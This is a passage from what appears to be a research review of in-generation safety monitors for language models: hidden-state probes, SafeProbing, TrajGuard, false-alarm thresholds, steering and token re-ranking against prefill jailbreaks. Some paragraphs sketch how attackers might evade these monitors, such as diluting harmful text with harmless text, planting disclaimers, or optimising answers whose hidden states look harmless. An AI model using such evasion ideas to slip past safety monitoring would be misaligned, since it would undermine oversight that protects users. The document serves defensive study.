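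The probe appears to do more than predict whether the model is about to refuse. When the researchers let a DeepSeek reasoning model continue from the inserted header, it refused less reliably than better-aligned models, but the probe still flagged nearly all the harmful answers. The original probes also kept working after fine-tuning. On Gemma 2 9B, 1,000 training steps on harmless instructions left detection above 99% for prefills of 100 tokens, and training on harmful answers left it at about 90%.

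The main test used long prefills from the jailbroken GPT model. The table shows the share each method caught on Gemma 2 9B after 500 harmful tokens. For the header probe, a "refusal" means the probe raised an alarm and the system stopped the answer.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header probe | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
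| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier model | 94.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 94.9% |

In all the open-weight models tested, detection stayed near 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length of the longest answer in the training data. The probe therefore doesn't seem to rely on a particular position in the text.

The comparison also shows that this test is fairly easy, because almost any competent reader can tell that something is wrong after 500 tokens of explicit instructions. Llama Guard 4, which reads only the text and not the target model's hidden states, caught more than 90% of the prefills. Granite Guardian, a similar classifier from IBM, caught between 95.6% and 99.6%.

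### The probability of a warning

SafeProbing also inserts text into a side copy of the answer, but it has no classifier on hidden states. It adds the words "Note that this is" to what the model has written so far and measures how surprised the model would be if the next words were "illegal and unethical". The measure is the average negative log-probability of those words:

L = −(1/n) Σ_i log P(d_i | prompt, answer so far, "Note that this is", d_<i)

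where d_1 to d_n are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low L means that the model finds the warning natural. The main threshold is 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token, and anything lower counts as an alarm.

SafeProbing is based on the observation that jailbroken models sometimes end a harmful answer with a disclaimer. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model detects the harm while writing but continues in order to keep the text fluent. The inserted words give the model a place to flag the harm. A model computes its next-word probabilities from its final hidden state, so SafeProbing in effect uses the model's own output layer where Any-Depth Alignment uses a trained probe.

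For the main version, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 1,000 examples to assign the warning a higher probability after harmful text and a lower one after harmless text. The original model still writes the answer, and the copy is used only for measurement. Averaged over seven jailbreaks, the share of safe outputs rose from 31% to 95% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 12% to 98% on Mistral 7B.

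The untrained version is better evidence about what models already represent. On three of the attacks, an average of 90% of the unmodified Qwen model's outputs were safe, compared with 93% for the trained copy. For Mistral, which had much weaker safety training, the figures were 87% and 98%. The untrained version did worse against DRA, an attack that disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it. On a smaller set of requests, only 48% to 55% of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GLM-4 9B were safe against this attack.

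L depends on the wording of the warning. On successful AutoDAN attacks, its average was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical", 2.28 for "against the law", and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful", so a threshold of 2.0 only makes sense for the first phrase. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this phrase detects harm best, but they compare the phrases only on harmful answers. A phrase that is likely under the model after any text would also score low, so a fair comparison needs the same figures for harmless text.

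The paper reports readings from several points within individual answers, which is unusual and informative. In one example, the user asks the model to fill in a table that is actually a tutorial on hacking databases.

| Point in the answer | L | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence, offering to improve the table | 8.63 | 0.02% |
| Title naming the hacking tutorial | 4.14 | 2% |
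| First step, about choosing a target | 1.85 | 16% |
| Third step, about finding weaknesses | 0.37 | 69% |
| Fifth step, about taking data | 0.62 | 54% |
| Last step, a disclaimer about the law | 5.91 | 0.3% |
| Closing remark about the layout | 6.49 | 0.2% |

The title states the harmful topic outright, but the alarm doesn't go off until the instructions. In TrajGuard's science fiction example, by contrast, the alarm went off when the model had only named the topic.

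The reading also disappears once the harmful part is over. When Zhao and colleagues measured L only at the end of the answer, 29% to 62% of Qwen's outputs were safe under the same three attacks, compared with 88% to 96% when they checked during the answer. Part of this drop may have little to do with harm. A model that has just written a disclaimer is unlikely to write another, so a high L at that point may only mean that a second warning would be repetitive. SafeProbing directly measures only whether the warning would be a natural next sentence. That usually goes along with harm, but an attacker could try to make the warning unnatural even in a harmful answer, for example by having the model add its own disclaimer after every step.

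### Why the papers disagree about ordinary tokens

Zhang and colleagues report that as an answer gets longer, the hidden states of its ordinary tokens become less useful for telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. Liu and colleagues report instead that these states come to reveal more about harm than the prompt does. Both papers find that the two kinds of conversation overlap at the end of the prompt. Both also use Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference between models can't explain the conflicting results.

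Some of the conflict comes from how Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap. Their claim about depth is based on t-SNE plots, which reduce hidden states to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. Two groups can be cleanly separable in 4,096 dimensions and still look mixed in such a plot. The accuracy figures on the plots have the same limitation, because they come from classifiers trained on the two-dimensional positions. The finding that header tokens beat ordinary tokens has stronger support, since it comes from probes on the full hidden states. But that comparison pools all depths, so it doesn't show that ordinary tokens get worse as the answer goes on.

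Averaging probably explains most of the rest, because a signal too weak to use in one token can be usable over a run of them. Suppose that harmful tokens score 1 on average and harmless ones 0, with a standard deviation of 2 for each token. A single harmful token outscores a single harmless one only 64% of the time. If the variation is independent from token to token, the average of 16 harmful tokens outscores the average of 16 harmless ones 92% of the time. Neighbouring tokens in real text aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller, but averaging would still help. The poor single-token results in RDS also fit this explanation.

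TrajGuard's tests don't show how much the averaging contributes. Shortening the window from eight tokens to four raised the attack success rate on Vicuna 7B only from 5% to 7%, but the other smoothing steps stayed in place. The paper doesn't test a version that reads one token at one layer.

The choice of layer is a less convincing explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that the header did better than ordinary tokens at every layer. However, TrajGuard combines eight layers, which could help in the same way as combining tokens.

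The texts also differ. Liu and colleagues read answers of up to about 128 tokens that the target model wrote itself, while Zhang and colleagues trained on up to 500 tokens of text that mostly came from elsewhere. If ordinary tokens do reveal harm less reliably deeper into an answer, much of the decline could happen after TrajGuard's answers end. SafeProbing's examples suggest this could happen because a long answer contains harmless stretches, and a reading taken in one of them may not detect any harm. The prefills used to test Any-Depth Alignment are harmful answers cut off partway, so we can't tell from them whether the header reading would also fade after the text turned harmless.

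The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that reading harm from a single ordinary token works poorly, while reading it from a run of tokens or a fixed inserted token works much better. It isn't clear which of those two is better. Finding out would require testing single-token probes, running averages and header probes on the same answers, at the same depths, with the same training data.

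### Harm or familiar wording

A probe can score well by recognising the attacks it was trained on. This is a concern for Any-Depth Alignment because the harmful training answers and the test prefills apparently came from the same kind of source, a jailbroken GPT model. The harmless answers came from other collections. The jailbroken model's answers have a recognisable style. One example in the paper includes a restatement of the request, a promise of an exhaustive step-by-step guide and a statement that ethics will be left aside. A probe that detected only this style could pass both the validation test and the prefill test.

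Zhang and colleagues' other experiments make this less likely. When the jailbreak is in the user's message, the target model writes the harmful answer in its own style, yet the header probe cut the average success rate of four such attacks on Gemma 2 9B from over 50% to 2%. The probe also flagged only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which Gemma also answered itself. Asking the model whether its answer was harmful flagged 20.6% of them. So the probe isn't simply reacting to alarming words or to one author.

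The probe could still be reacting to the prompt, which also shapes the header's hidden state. Jailbreak prompts look very different from XSTest's short questions. Putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates would test this. If the probe detects harm, its score should stay low for these prompts.

The prefill results have the same weakness, but it is more serious. Every prefill in that test followed a plainly harmful request, and Kwon's probe could already identify AdvBench requests from the prompt alone. A header probe that used only the request, and nothing from the answer, might do nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues found overlap at depth 0, which suggests that the request isn't always enough, but that was on their training conversations, and the test requests are blunter.

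To test whether a probe detects harm in the request or in the answer, one set of conversations would pair a harmful request with a harmless answer, such as the poem that Kwon's models wrote after the opening "Sure, here is a poem about". Another would pair a harmless message, such as "Please continue", with a harmful prefill. A probe that detects harm in the answer should give the poem a low score and the prefill a high score, while one that detects harm in the request would get both wrong. The jailbroken model's answers to ordinary questions would make a good third set, since they have the suspicious style without the harm.

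Probes could also be tested on answers that switch between harmless and harmful content. Tian and colleagues' fine-tuned models often opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content, so a good probe's score should be low during the apology and rise when the instructions start. The RDS classifier would probably do the reverse. SafeProbing's hacking example comes closest to passing such a test. The request stays the same, but the reading moves from harmless to harmful and back as the answer does. The researchers chose to print this one example, so it shows that such a reading is possible but not how often it occurs.

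None of the text in these tests was written with the probe in mind. An attacker who has the model's weights and knows how the probe works could search for harmful answers whose hidden states look harmless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TrajGuard has no defense against this yet.

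## From repeated readings to a decision: thresholds, false alarms and delay

A prompt check makes one decision per request, so its false alarm rate is also the share of harmless requests it disturbs. A decoding check can raise a false alarm every time it runs. A threshold that works well for one check can interrupt a large share of harmless answers when a defence applies it hundreds of times. Several methods can prevent this, but most of them delay the alarm.

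### How false alarms add up

Suppose a check has a false alarm rate of q and runs n times during a harmless answer. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the false-alarm rate per check, q, is 0.1%, a harmless 500-token answer has a 39% chance of being interrupted when the check runs at every token, and a 2% chance when it runs at every 25th. Keeping that chance to 1% over 500 checks requires a q of about 0.002%, 50 times lower.

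These figures are only illustrative, because readings within one answer are correlated. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so a high score at one token makes a high score at the next more likely. If all 500 readings rose and fell together, the false alarm rate per answer would stay at 0.1%. A real probe's rate will usually be between 0.1% and 39%. Correlation also concentrates false alarms in certain answers. A long harmless answer about toxicology might set off dozens, while a cake recipe sets off none.

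Developers can set a threshold without assuming independence. They run the probe over complete harmless answers, record the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only 1% of those scores exceed. The 1% rate holds only for answers similar in length and subject to the ones used to set the threshold. Under the formula above, a threshold tuned to 1% on 500-token answers would interrupt about 6% of harmless 3,000-token answers.

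Liu and colleagues set TrajGuard's threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores from harmless text, aiming for a false alarm rate of at most 0.5%. If they pooled the scores from all tokens, that limit applies to each reading rather than to each answer. On Vicuna 7B, the hidden-state score raised 6 alarms per 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions and 47 per 100 harmless XSTest prompts, before a second check dismissed most of these alarms.

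The best evidence on the effect of length comes from prompts. Kramár and colleagues padded harmless coding requests with code from public repositories, producing prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also hid requests for help with cyber-attacks in similar padding. They had set every threshold using short prompts.

| How the probe combines its readings | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
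|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest single-token scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

All four probes had similar false alarm rates on short prompts. On long ones, averaging over all tokens diluted the signal from the harmful request, while relying on the highest single-token scores flagged most harmless prompts. That second false alarm rate depends on the probe's details, since another version of the same probe flagged only 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. The table isn't a clean comparison of the rules because the four probes also differ in earlier steps. Training directly on long prompts also worked for one type of probe but made training 22 times as expensive.

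### Averaging over a window

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more harm. In the earlier made-up example, harmful tokens scored 1 on average and harmless ones 0, with a standard deviation of 2. Keeping false alarms to 0.002% per check would require a threshold of about 8.2, which only 0.016% of harmful tokens would exceed.

Averaging the readings allows a lower threshold. If the variation were independent from token to token, an average over 16 tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.5 and need a threshold of 2.05, which harmful text would exceed 1.8% of the time. An average over 64 tokens would exceed its threshold on harmful text 46% of the time. The variation is correlated across tokens, so the real gain is smaller.

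The cost is delay, because the window still contains harmless tokens after the harm begins. Suppose the score jumps from 0 to 1 at the first harmful token and stays there. A 16-token average then takes 8 tokens to reach 0.5. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, follow Cunningham and colleagues in smoothing this average a second time:

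ẑ_t = 0.1 z̄_t + 0.9 ẑ_{t−1}

where z̄_t is the 16-token average at token t. With both steps, the same jump takes 16 tokens to reach 0.5 and 31 tokens to reach 0.9. Raising the threshold therefore also makes the alarm later.

He and colleagues argue that smoothing doesn't fix a probe that has learned the wrong thing. Their training data, long conversations about biological and chemical weapons, has one label per conversation. Existing training methods give the most weight to the few highest-scoring windows, so the probe can learn to react to isolated technical terms. The researchers instead train on the average of the eight highest windows:

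z_seq = (1/8) × (sum of the eight highest z̄_t)

A conversation now counts as harmful only if eight windows score high, and as harmless only if even its eight most suspicious windows score low. A second training term penalises scores that vary a lot among the suspicious parts of harmless conversations. Applying that penalty to harmful conversations too gave worse results, probably because real harm can appear in several separate places.

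This rule is weaker than it sounds because the windows overlap. Each token falls in up to 16 of them, so one extremely high token could raise all eight. The rule also applies only during training. In use, the probe outputs the smoothed score ẑ_t.

Even so, on two biological test sets with Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC rose from 97.40% to 98.21%. The AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that no one would deploy. He and colleagues report a larger gain at a 1% false alarm rate, where the share of harmful conversations caught rose by 35.55%.

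The gains were smaller on the chemical tests. The AUC, limited here to false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, rose from 78.9% to 81.7% on Llama, from 73.5% to 76.2% on Qwen3 8B, and from 76.4% to 78.1% on Gemma 2 9B. The Llama gain is about as large as the variation between training runs, although scores rose on all three models. Having the probe read each layer's MLP output instead of the hidden state made more difference, raising the Llama score by 12 points.

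### Requiring several high readings

A trigger can also wait for several high readings in a row. If each high reading had a 50% chance of being followed by another, only a quarter of runs would last at least three tokens, so waiting for the third would remove three-quarters of the alarms. This helps if false alarms tend to be shorter than real ones.

TrajGuard waits until its smoothed score has stayed above the threshold for three tokens in a row. Liu and colleagues varied this number and the length of the averaging window separately on Vicuna 7B. The false alarm figures are increases over the undefended model, measured after the second check.

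| Setting | Attack success rate | Added false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 high reading | 2% | 8.9 points |
| 3 high readings (default) | 5% | 1.5 points |
| 5 high readings | 10% | 0.8 points |
| 4-token window | 7% | 2.4 points |
| 8-token window (default) | 5% | 1.5 points |
| 12-token window | 3% | 1.3 points |

Waiting for the third reading removed about five-sixths of the added false alarms. Waiting for a fifth removed few more and doubled the success rate of attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra successes to later interception, but a delay of two more tokens seems too short to explain the increase by itself. More likely, the score in some attacks never stays above the threshold for five tokens, so the alarm never goes off.

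Lengthening the window improved both figures in this test, but the researchers chose eight tokens over twelve to keep the delay short. The comparison covers one model and answers of at most about 128 tokens, so the best settings for longer answers could differ.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a monitor with a similar rule. It scores the answer at each token and counts the answer as unsafe once a "debounced" trigger fires, meaning one built to ignore brief spikes.

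### Checking at intervals

Running the check less often reduces false alarms and saves compute. The compute saving matters for Any-Depth Alignment because each check runs the model on a re-inserted header. Zhang and colleagues put each check at about 25 ms, roughly the time the model needs for one ordinary token, plus 2 to 3 MB of memory. The time stays nearly constant as the answer grows because the check reuses the cache. A separate classifier that had to reread the text took almost 500 ms on a 10,000-token answer.

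The researchers checked every 25 tokens in their tests of jailbreak prompts, and they mention 100 tokens as a possible interval. For a 500-token answer, checking every 25 tokens takes 20 checks and adds about half a second of work, or 4%. Checking every 100 tokens takes five checks and adds 1%. Checking at every token would roughly double the work.

Harmful text that begins just after a check can't be detected until the next one. Checking every 25 tokens allows up to 25 harmful tokens in the meantime, and checking every 100 allows up to 100, enough for a short paragraph of instructions. The average delay is about half the interval between checks.

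A fixed interval can also end mid-sentence, so that the classifier has only a fragment to classify. *SentGuard* (2026) instead checks at sentence boundaries, as a middle course between checking every token and checking only the finished answer. Checking every token allows the fastest reaction, but it needs one classifier call per token and often classifies incomplete text. Waiting for the finished answer provides the full context but leaves no chance to intervene. *SentGuard* trains its classifier on answers cut off after each sentence, which matches the text the classifier receives in use.

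That kind of training matters because a classifier built for finished answers may do badly on partial ones. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng et al., 2025) identifies this mismatch as a weakness of previous monitors that stop answers partway through, and trains its own monitor on labels for both whole answers and single tokens. *PGuard* (2026) trains on labelled segments instead, which avoids labelling every token.

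### Calling a stronger check

Some false alarms from a lightweight first stage are acceptable if a slower, more accurate check reviews them. In TrajGuard, the target model performs this check. If it classifies the paused answer as safe, TrajGuard resets the score to zero and the answer continues. Without the reset, the old high score would trigger another alarm almost at once. But the reset also gives a real attack a few more tokens before the score can pass the threshold again.

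The ablation on Vicuna 7B shows what each stage contributes.

| Version | Added false alarms | Added time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state score alone | 18.4 points | 0.8 ms |
| Model's own judgement every 40 tokens | 1.0 point | 750 ms |
| Both stages | 1.0 point | 190 ms |

The second stage takes up almost all the time, and the first saves time by controlling when the second runs. On these harmless prompts, the two together were as accurate as regular judging and took about a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues' headline figure for the whole system is 5.2 ms per token. That would match 190 ms per answer only if the answers averaged about 37 tokens, so the two timings may come from different prompts.

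A stronger second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage misses, because it never receives the text. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead. If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the prompt passes, and if it is above the upper one, the system raises an alarm without further review. Prompts with scores in between go to a language model. The lower threshold can be set well below the score at which the probe alone would raise an alarm, so the language model can catch some attacks that the probe scores only moderately.

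Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that combining the two can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain. The second stage also misses attacks. When a model rewrote attacks as stories, Flash alone missed 21% of them, and the researchers' chosen probe missed 42%.

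These tests cover prompts, where the system makes one decision before the answer starts. If the two-threshold arrangement ran during an answer, it would check the score repeatedly, and each check would be another chance for the score to fall in the middle band. The share of answers that need the language model could therefore be much higher than 8%.

### How much harmful text comes first

We can compare the delays using the earlier 200-token answer that turns harmful at token 60. We assume that the probe's score jumps from 0 to 1 at that token and the threshold is 0.5.

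| Trigger | First alarm at token | Harmful tokens by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, no smoothing | 60 | 1 |
| 16-token average | 67 | 8 |
| 16-token average, smoothed again | 75 | 16 |
| Every 25 tokens | 75 | 16 |
| Every 25 tokens, two high readings needed | 100 | 41 |
| Every 100 tokens | 100 | 41 |

Real scores rise more gradually, which adds to all of these delays. TrajGuard's first alarm came after about 18 to 33 tokens on average for most attacks, and after about 86 for DeepInception, which hides the request in role play. Because these tokens are counted from the start of the answer, a late alarm may mean that the detector was slow or that the answer opened harmlessly, and the averages don't separate the two.

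Li and colleagues report delay as a share of the answer. Their monitor reached a macro F1 score above 0.95 after seeing the first 18% of the tokens on average. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, and macro F1 averages it over the harmful and harmless classes.) That share is 90 tokens in a 500-token answer and 540 in a 3,000-token answer. The average also gives little information about harm that starts late, since no monitor can detect harm in the first 18% of an answer if it begins halfway through.

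An F1 score of 0.95 may also be too low for deployment. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, a monitor that misses 5% of the harmful ones and flags 5% of the harmless ones has this score. Interrupting one harmless answer in 20 would be unacceptable in most products.

The user doesn't have to see the text generated before an alarm. SentGuard displays a sentence only after the classifier has approved it, and the model writes the next sentence in the meantime. This delays the text slightly, but an alarm can come before the user sees any of the harmful sentence. TrajGuard instead pauses the model during the second check, so no further text accumulates. However, holding text back protects only the user, because the harmful tokens are still in the model's cache.

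### What the false alarm rates measure

The published rates count different events, so a lower number doesn't always mean a better detector.

| Study | What counts as a false alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Any check flags a harmless answer | 0.4% on XSTest, 0% to 1.8% on seven other benchmarks |
| Liu and colleagues | Increase over the undefended model, after the second check | 1.5 points on XSTest, 0 on Alpaca |
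| He and colleagues | A harmless conversation scores above the threshold | Fixed at 1% to compare detection rates |
| Kramár and colleagues | A harmless prompt scores above the threshold | 0.7% on short prompts, 1.2% on long ones |

Tests of a decoding check should count an answer as flagged if any check fires, because this includes the false alarms that accumulate over repeated checks. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses the same rule to compare several monitors that run during generation. Zhang and colleagues report figures for Gemma 2 9B and describe the checks in this test only as periodic. The rates would probably change with the interval between checks. The 0.4% rate on XSTest is also a rough estimate, because it represents one of 250 harmless prompts. The highest rate, 1.8%, came from a set of difficult reasoning problems.

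In Liu and colleagues' baseline, undefended Vicuna 7B already had a false alarm rate of 37% on XSTest. An alarm during an answer that was already a refusal presumably doesn't add to the false alarm count. Their 1.5 points and Zhang and colleagues' 0.4% therefore measure different things, even though both come from XSTest.

A low false alarm rate on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.3% of XSTest's harmless prompts but 13.2% of MMLU's exam questions, although XSTest is the set designed to cause false alarms. Exam questions were the easier set in a test by He and colleagues. On the measure limited to low false alarm rates, their probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.9% at separating chemical-weapons requests from MMLU science questions, but only 68.0% at separating them from real users' harmless chemistry questions. The MMLU result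 is therefore a poor guide to how often the probe would interrupt a chemistry student.

The acceptable false alarm rate also depends on how rare attacks are. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a 1% rate produces about 100 false alarms for every harmful answer. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack. This weighting keeps interruptions rare for most users but allows more of them for security professionals.

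Long expert conversations remain difficult for all these methods. Averaging and repeated readings remove brief spikes, but He and colleagues found that sustained technical discussion can keep a probe's score high, much as real attack planning does. Waiting longer doesn't help if the score for a harmless conversation stays high too. He and colleagues also note that an attacker could mix harmless text into a harmful answer to keep the average below the alarm threshold, but they didn't test their probe against this.

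## What to do once harmful text has begun: steer, stop or start again

By the time a decoding check flags an answer, the answer usually contains harmful text. The defence can steer the tokens that follow, stop the answer, or delete part of it and have the model regenerate that part. Steering interrupts the answer least, but it leaves the harmful text in place, where it continues to influence every new token.

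### Why a late start makes steering harder

In the attention step, the newest token t takes a weighted sum over all the tokens so far:

o_t = Σ_j a_tj v_j

Here v_j is the cached value vector of token j. The weight a_tj depends on that token's cached key and on a query that the model computes from token t's hidden state. Steering token t changes its query in the layers above, so it can shift weight from some earlier tokens to others, but it can't change those tokens' keys and values.

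In the answer that turns harmful at token 60, the alarm comes at token 75 and steering starts at token 76. That token attends to 16 harmful tokens that the model processed without steering. By token 85, the text has ten steered tokens and the same 16 unsteered ones. After a 500-token prefill, the ratio would be ten to 500. Attention doesn't weight all tokens equally, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

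A defence could recompute the cache by processing the harmful text again with steering on, which takes a single pass because all the words are already there. But the words remain, and the most likely continuation of half a set of instructions is the rest of them. In tests by Yang and colleagues, 500-token prefills succeeded against an undefended model 82% to 91% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Kwon's attention experiments suggest that timing also matters, since blocking attention to the planted words restored some refusals early in the answer and almost none later.

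### Where steering works under a prefill

Kwon tested steering directly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 100 AdvBench requests whose answers began with "Sure, here is". Kwon steered by adding the harm direction that the probe reads at layer 12, scaled to about the length of a typical hidden state there. As a control, Kwon added random vectors of the same length at right angles to the harm direction.

When Kwon steered the whole answer, including the planted words, along the harm direction, the model refused 48% of the harmful requests, compared with 14% for the random vectors. It also refused 12% of harmless requests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from the random vectors is 22 to 46 points, so the harm direction has a real effect. However, the 24 random vectors ranged from 0% to 60%, so some of them worked better than the harm direction. On requests that Kwon had not used to find the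 direction, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Steering the prompt as well as the answer raised refusal of harmful requests to 58%, but it also raised refusal of harmless ones to 40%. Kwon attributes the harmless refusals to steering making the model represent a harmless request as harmful. Steering only the answer, but more strongly, also led the model to refuse more harmless requests. At one and a half times the strength, it refused 74% of harmful requests and 28% of harmless ones, and at double strength the text became incoherent.

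Part of the effect may come from disruption. In another test, Kwon replaced the hidden state at the start of the answer with an average taken from harmful prompts, and the model refused every request. It also refused every request when the average came from harmless prompts. Breaking the link to the planted words was apparently enough to make this model fall back on refusing.

Kwon then varied which tokens received the harm direction. The window covered the four planted tokens and the 18 the model generated. The last three rows come from a follow-up with fewer requests.

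| Tokens steered | Strength | Harmful requests refused | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole window | Normal | 41% | 100 |
| First half (planted tokens and about seven generated ones) | Normal | 42% | 100 |
| Second half | Double | 6% | 100 |
| Whole window | Half | 0% | 100 |
| Planted tokens and the first generated one | Normal | 10% | 60 |
| First seven generated tokens only | Normal | 3% | 60 |
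| First half, repeated | Normal | 57% | 60 |

Nearly all of the effect comes from steering the first half of the window. Within that half, steering the planted tokens and one generated token restored few refusals, and steering only generated tokens restored almost none. Kwon calls the planted tokens the place where the steering takes hold, but the table shows that steering must also cover the next few tokens.

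A prompt check can finish before the steered layers process the planted words, so the defence can steer the whole first half of the window. A decoding check that fires at token 20 can't do this unless the defence reprocesses the earlier tokens. These results therefore favour the prompt check for a plainly harmful request with a short prefill.

Short prefills are also easier to steer away from. Steering restored refusal to 86% of requests when the prefill was only "Sure,", but to between 6% and 12% when it was "Sure, here is a detailed step-by-step guide:". When Kwon had the model sample its words at random instead of always taking the likeliest one, restored refusals fell from 50% to 21%.

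The refusal rates understate the benefit somewhat, because many answers that didn't refuse were harmless anyway. In one such answer, the model began a guide to making an explosive and then remarked that the information wasn't real. Such an answer might be safe enough for a defence, though it would be a poor reply to a legitimate question.

### Adding the model's own refusing state

Kwon had more success with a different vector. Using 260 AdvBench requests, Kwon recorded the hidden states over the first several generated tokens, once without a prefill, when the model refused, and once with it, when the model complied. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

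d = mean of h while refusing − mean of h while complying

Kwon added d to prefilled answers to 100 other requests. Adding it over the first half of the window restored refusal to 74%, while a random vector of the same length restored none. Steering the whole window gave 78%, and steering only the first token gave 13%. The text did not become repetitive, as it can under strong steering. On Phi-3-mini, the same procedure restored refusal to 69%, against 2% for the random vector.

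The vector raised refusals of harmless requests with the same opening only from 12% to 18%. If it simply forced the words of an apology into the answer, those refusals should have risen much further. Kwon's standard harmless requests are ordinary instructions, though, and the vector might cause more refusals of prompts that only sound harmful.

Kwon's account leaves some doubt about which tokens the vector changes. The main text describes adding it to the early generated tokens, but an appendix describes using the same positions as in the earlier experiment, which include the planted words. If the vector changes only generated tokens, a defence could leave the cached prefill unchanged and still recover most refusals. If it also changes the planted tokens, the defence has to intervene while the model processes them, as with the harm direction. Either way, the steering starts no later than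 the model's first free token.

Kwon attributes the better result to using the full state instead of a single direction. This can't be quite right, because the average difference between refusing and complying is also one vector, and adding it moves the hidden state along one line. A better explanation is that this vector contains more features. The harm direction comes from a probe that separates harmful from harmless requests at the end of the prompt, so it contains little besides harmfulness. The difference between refusing and complying also includes the tone of the answer, the words the model is about to write and the influence of the planted opening. If the decision to refuse depends on many such features, changing all of them a little can work even when changing only one does not.

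This would also explain why the decision vector that Kwon built from requests with a mild prefill failed. Those requests all had the same opening, so the vector did not capture how a prefilled answer differs from an ordinary one. The vectors' lengths may also matter, since Kwon compared each vector with a random one of equal length but not with the other vectors.

Both experiments used the same injection strengths and positions for every request, without a probe to trigger the steering. The two models have 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and the answers in the position and state-transfer tests ran to only 18 generated tokens. Even the second half of Kwon's window starts about eight tokens after the prefill. The results show that steering gets much weaker within a few tokens, but they provide no direct evidence about an alarm at token 200, where a model may also be at a natural break in the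 text.

### Returning hidden states to a safe region

Another way to steer is to define a safe region and correct only the hidden states that leave it. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn such a region from labelled examples. It is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and a hidden state is inside it if it satisfies every one of K conditions:

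w_k · h ≤ b_k, for k = 1, …, K

Each condition describes one side, or facet, of the region. Different facets came to detect different kinds of unsafe content, though training didn't assign them topics. When a hidden state violates a condition during generation, the algorithm steers it back towards the region without changing the model's weights.

If a hidden state violates only one condition, the shortest correction is

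h′ = h − ((w · h − b) / |w|²) w

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the region contains all states whose first number is at most 3 and whose second is at most 2. The state (5, 1) moves to (3, 1), while (2, 1) stays put. A fixed vector would move both by the same amount. Here the correction grows with the state's distance from the region, so a harmless state just outside the region changes only slightly.

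Two later papers try alternatives to the polytope's flat sides. *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns regions with curved boundaries. It calculates the correction with a direct formula based on control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep machines within safe limits, and presents this as faster than the polytope method. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) tests cones, which classify a hidden state by its angle to a central axis. Cones tended to do better than flat sides for categories of harm whose hidden states point in similar directions.

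A better shape makes the correction more precise, but the correction still changes only the current token, not the cached text. These methods have an advantage over late steering if they run from the first token and correct small departures before harmful text builds up. They lose that advantage when an attacker supplies the first 500 tokens, unless the defence also corrects those tokens as the model processes them. They also depend on reading the hidden states accurately. Zhang and colleagues list the polytope among the methods that track the hidden states of ordinary answer tokens, and their own probes were less accurate on those tokens than on an inserted header.

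### Choosing safer words

RDS changes which token the model picks without altering the hidden states. At each step it takes the model's k most likely next tokens, computes the hidden state each would produce, and scores those states with its classifier. It then picks the next token by that score instead of by probability.

In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the user asks for the best way to steal a car. The answer starts "The best way of stealing a car is" and goes on to call this "not advisable". If the model gave "to" a probability of 50% after "is" and "not" only 3%, ordinary decoding would rarely choose "not", but re-ranking could choose it as long as it was among the k candidates. The sentence stays grammatical because every candidate is a plausible continuation under the model.

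On three sets of plain harmful requests, RDS cut average compliance from 42% to 5% on Vicuna 7B and from 28% to 1% on Vicuna 13B. The other three models complied with 2% to 9% of requests without the defence and none with it. Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts did not rise for any model. In a separate quality test on harmless requests, the average score out of 5 fell slightly, from 4.63 to 4.42 on Llama 2.

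Computing a hidden state for every candidate slows generation. When the full model did this, Vicuna 7B's speed fell from 42 tokens per second to 21. RDS normally uses a small network to predict the hidden states instead, which raised the speed to 73. Small prediction networks are a general method for speeding up generation, so a fair comparison would give the undefended model one too.

The main limit of re-ranking is the list of candidates. If none of the k tokens leads towards a refusal, there is nothing safe to choose. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this, and it matters most after a prefill. Qi and colleagues found that an aligned model's predictions deep in a harmful answer closely match those of its base model, so refusing words may not make the list. The RDS experiments don't include planted answers. (The paper uses "prefill" for the prompt.)

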